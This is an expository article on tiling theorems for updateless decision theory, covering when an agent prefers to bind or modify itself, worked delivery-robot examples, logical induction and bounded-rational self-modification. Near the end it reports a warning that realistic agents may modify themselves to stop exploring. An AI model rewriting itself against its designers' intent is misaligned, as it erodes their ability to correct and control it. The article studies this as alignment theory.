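One way to exclude such cases is to assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its acts looks at least as good as the agent's corresponding act when considered alone. The effective version of the agent's policy is exactly as good as the policy itself, so each of its acts looks at least as good as the one the agent chose. None of the effective version's acts is self-modifying, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues call this premise “a bold and unjustifiable assumption”, because it amounts to assuming that the agent already believes its decisions are good.

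### The main proof

Their main theorem reaches the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 by having the agent reason about how it will decide. To see how it works, suppose a delivery robot chooses a full or half load in the morning, and a tunnel or bridge at a fork in the evening:

| | Tunnel | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | 10 | 7 |
| Half load | 6 | 5 |

In the morning it can also weld its steering so that it will have to take one of the routes. The theorem has five assumptions:

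- Limited self-modification: each modification fixes one act at one other observation, and that act does not modify the agent further.
- Fine-grained fairness: welding the steering for the bridge has the same expected utility as pretending to weld it and then taking the bridge.
- Faith in joint argmax: the robot expects to do at least as well by taking “whichever route belongs to the best combination” as it would with the best combination it could name.
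- Action coordination: the robot is certain that this route is also the one that looks best when it considers the fork alone.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the robot is certain that it will use UDT 1.0 at the fork, though it need not know which route this will lead it to take.

Now take any modification, such as carrying half a load and welding the steering for the bridge.

1. By fine-grained fairness, this is worth the same as carrying half a load and taking the bridge with the steering free, which is 5.
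2. Choosing the best load for the bridge cannot make things worse. It raises the value to 7.
3. Choosing the best combination of load and route cannot make things worse either. It raises the value to 10.
4. By faith in joint argmax, the robot expects at least as much if it chooses the best load and takes whichever route belongs to the best combination.
5. By action coordination, this is the route that UDT 1.0 would choose at the fork.
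6. The robot is already certain that it will take the route UDT 1.0 chooses, so we can drop this condition without changing the expected utility. What remains is the value of choosing the best load and leaving the steering alone.

The modification is therefore no better than staying unbound. The robot could also take a full load and weld its steering for the tunnel, which is worth 10 as well. The theorem allows this because it rules out only a strict preference for self-modification.

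An appendix proves the stronger conclusion that no modification is better than its own twin. The proof also requires that learning what the agent does at one observation never changes which act is best at another. The robot's table meets this condition because a full load and the tunnel are each best whatever else the robot does. The condition would fail if a full load did not fit through the tunnel.

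### Reasons to bind when an assumption fails

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online document that names no author or date, describes the theorem as requiring a coherent prior and logical omniscience. A coherent prior obeys the laws of probability, and a logically omniscient agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. If any of the assumptions fails, the agent may have a reason to bind itself:

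- Without fine-grained fairness, an insurer might pay 1 to robots with welded steering. Welding it for the tunnel would then be worth 11 and leaving it free only 10.
- Without limited self-modification, an agent could fix several acts at once. Suppose it presses a button three times, and gets $10 if all three presses are green, $5 if all are red, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red each time, fixing one later press is useless, but fixing both later presses and pressing green now would raise its payoff from $5 to $10.
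- Without faith in joint argmax, the robot might doubt how its own calculation will turn out. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that it will choose the bridge, leaving the steering free is worth 9.4, so it would rather weld it for the tunnel.
- Without action coordination, an agent can get stuck pressing the red button twice, as in the earlier example.
- Without knowledge of its decision procedure, the robot might expect some other rule to take over at the fork. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that it will follow the traffic over the bridge, leaving the steering free is worth 9.7.
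- Without a coherent prior, supposing something that the robot already regards as certain might change its estimates. It might value a full load at 10 on the supposition that it follows its rule, but at 9 otherwise, even though it is certain that it will follow the rule. Welding the steering for the tunnel would then look better than leaving it free.

Demski and colleagues compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The robot doesn't need to know which route it will take, but it must estimate the value of its choice as accurately as if it did. They admit that this requirement almost defeats the purpose of letting later decisions be unpredictable.

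Another problem would arise if the robot had already worked out which route it would take. If that were the tunnel, it would give the bridge a probability of zero. The expected utility given that it takes the bridge would then be undefined, so UDT 1.0 could not compare the routes.

The proof also requires the agent to estimate its own estimates, which can lead to contradictions unless the agent uses a special framework for reasoning about itself. Demski and colleagues describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

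### Early modifications and later decisions

Fine-grained fairness can fail even if nobody rewards or punishes self-modification. UDT 1.0 treats an act as evidence about everything correlated with it, including what other agents do. Fine-grained fairness therefore requires an early modification to have the same correlations with the environment as the later decision it determines.

Suppose a newly built AI system will have to decide in a thousand years, when it is far more capable, whether to do a favour for a distant counterpart. The favour costs 2, and a favour in return is worth 10. The counterpart began with a similar design and faced a similar early choice about binding itself, but the two systems will have little in common by the time the favours are due. The new system might value its options as follows:

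| Option | Chance that the counterpart helps | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bind itself now to help | 90% | 7 |
| Stay free and help later | 50% | 3 |
| Stay free and refuse later | 50% | 5 |

The system does the same thing for its counterpart in the first two rows, and nobody needs to inspect its code. UDT 1.0 still recommends binding because the early choice, unlike the later one, is evidence that the counterpart made the same choice.

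If the later decision alone were correlated with the counterpart's, binding would be worth 3 and helping later would be worth 7, so the system would have no reason to bind itself, even though fine-grained fairness would still fail. The main proof needs only half of fine-grained fairness, namely that a modification is worth no more than its twin followed by the later act that the modification would have forced.

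Even half of it is a strong assumption for an agent that will change a lot. A new system's choice may mostly be evidence about other new systems, while its choice in a thousand years may mostly be evidence about other mature ones. An agent that binds itself for this reason is not making a mistake by its own estimate, but its design does not tile.

### Agents that are still calculating

Demski and colleagues hope to drop the assumption of omniscience by building on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time. A logical inductor sets these probabilities like prices in a market, so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits by betting against them.

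A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for UDT because an updateless agent keeps relying on its prior. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use the results of later calculations unless it has a good reason not to, and they illustrate the idea with a counterfactual mugging.

The predictor asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has an unknown bias, but the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and always pay.

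To treat calculations in the same way, an updateless agent needs a probability for each set of beliefs it might later reach. But a logical inductor has not yet assigned probabilities to claims long enough to describe those beliefs in full. Demski and colleagues describe a modification by Sam Eisenstat that fills in the missing probabilities. They conjecture that some further conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem, but have not proved one.

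There is an older tiling argument for logical inductors that do not use UDT. In the long run, such an agent expects its own choices over a fixed number of steps to be at least as good as those of any fast program that acts without observing its surroundings. The argument reveals several obstacles to a more general result:

- The agent has to work out what the other program would do, so the argument does not cover programs as complex as the agent itself.
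- Small doubts add up. An agent that is 99% sure of choosing well at each step is only about 37% sure of doing so for a hundred steps.
- If the agent will forget some of what it knows now, its later judgement may be a poor guide.
- The agent gets no feedback about rewrites that it has never tried.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a forum post, avoids some of these obstacles by looking only one step ahead. It assumes that the agent can find out what any rival program would do next and copy it. Without this assumption, an agent might bind itself even in a fair environment. For example, an agent that is rewarded for a dance but only half remembers the steps would gain by handing control to a program that knows them. If the agent could see the program's next move, it could copy that move and stay unbound.

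The post also assumes that "I take an action" has the same expected utility as the particular action the agent will take. An agent that follows CDT can violate this assumption when it plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor. It learns to expect half a point from each of heads and tails, because whichever it does not choose would have won. But it expects zero points from "I take an action", because it always loses. By these estimates, it would gain by binding itself to heads, although a predictor that noticed the commitment would still win.

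Commenters also questioned the post's assumption about how far an agent can trust its future probabilities. The author replied that the assumption was meant only for claims the agent would settle by the next step, and later became less confident in it even for those claims.

### Tiling without omniscience

The unsigned document is an attempt to replace omniscience with learning. It cites a manuscript from September 2025, so it must be more recent. A brief search turned up no review of it, and perhaps no one else has checked its proofs.

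It first bounds the effect of small failures of faith in joint argmax. If the robot values its later choice at most ε below the best combination, and the other assumptions hold exactly, no modification can look better than staying unbound by more than ε. The robot that valued its free choice at 9.4 had a shortfall of 0.6, so it would give up at most 0.6 to weld its steering.

The document then considers agents that face the same decision repeatedly and learn from the results. It argues that the average shortfall over all rounds so far tends to zero, as do the average errors in the action coordination and decision procedure steps. On average, the agent's preference for self-modification then disappears.

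This version still requires that what the agent does at one observation be no evidence about what it does at another. Suppose the values are:

| Act now | If the other act is X | If the other act is Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B by 0.1 whether the agent's other act is X or Y. But if choosing A is evidence that the other act is Y, and choosing B is evidence that it is X, then A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8, so UDT 1.0 chooses B. The agent could get 0.9 by choosing A and binding itself to X.

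The document proposes two ways to do without this kind of independence. One is to consider only situations in which the agent's actual act at one observation is best whatever it does at the other. The result holds for those situations, but the best policy may lie outside them.

The other option is for the agent to commit to trying every combination of acts infinitely often, but less and less frequently. If each combination has a stable average reward, the agent will eventually learn which is best. Fine-grained fairness means it does not have to try any irreversible modifications. For example, a robot can learn what welding its steering for the bridge would be worth by driving over the bridge with the steering free.

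An agent that uses this method has no lasting reason to bind itself, but only because it is already committed to exploring, and it may not want to keep that commitment. Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents may modify themselves to stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility. The argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* also fails if the agent explores, even though exploration helps to keep the probabilities it relies on well defined.

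An average that tends to zero is also a weak guarantee against permanent changes. Suppose the agent strictly prefers to modify itself only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Those are just 1,000 of the first million rounds, and the average preference tends to zero. But a permanent modification could happen in any one of those rounds.

### Imperfect choices

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that small errors can also undermine the theorem about realistic agents. They consider an agent that may choose any option whose expected value is within ε of the best. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the value it loses from then on can be as high as

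min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The loss can grow exponentially because the agent discounts the future. Suppose γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, so the future is worth at most 10. At the start, the agent values everything from step 67 onwards at less than 0.01, so it may accept a modification that would ruin all of it. When the agent reaches step 67, it will have lost everything it could still have achieved.

This is compatible with the finding that an agent with a shortfall of ε can prefer self-modification by at most ε. That limit applies to the agent's valuation when it decides, while Tětek and colleagues measure the loss from the later date.

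The loss does not grow over time if the agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, discount factor or model of the environment. With the same γ, an error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 0.2. The agent still judges each modification correctly by its own slightly mistaken standards, so it has no reason to adopt worse ones.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect optimiser would do so badly. But they doubt that perfect optimisation is possible in any complex environment, so a designer cannot rely on the original theorem just because an agent optimises almost perfectly.
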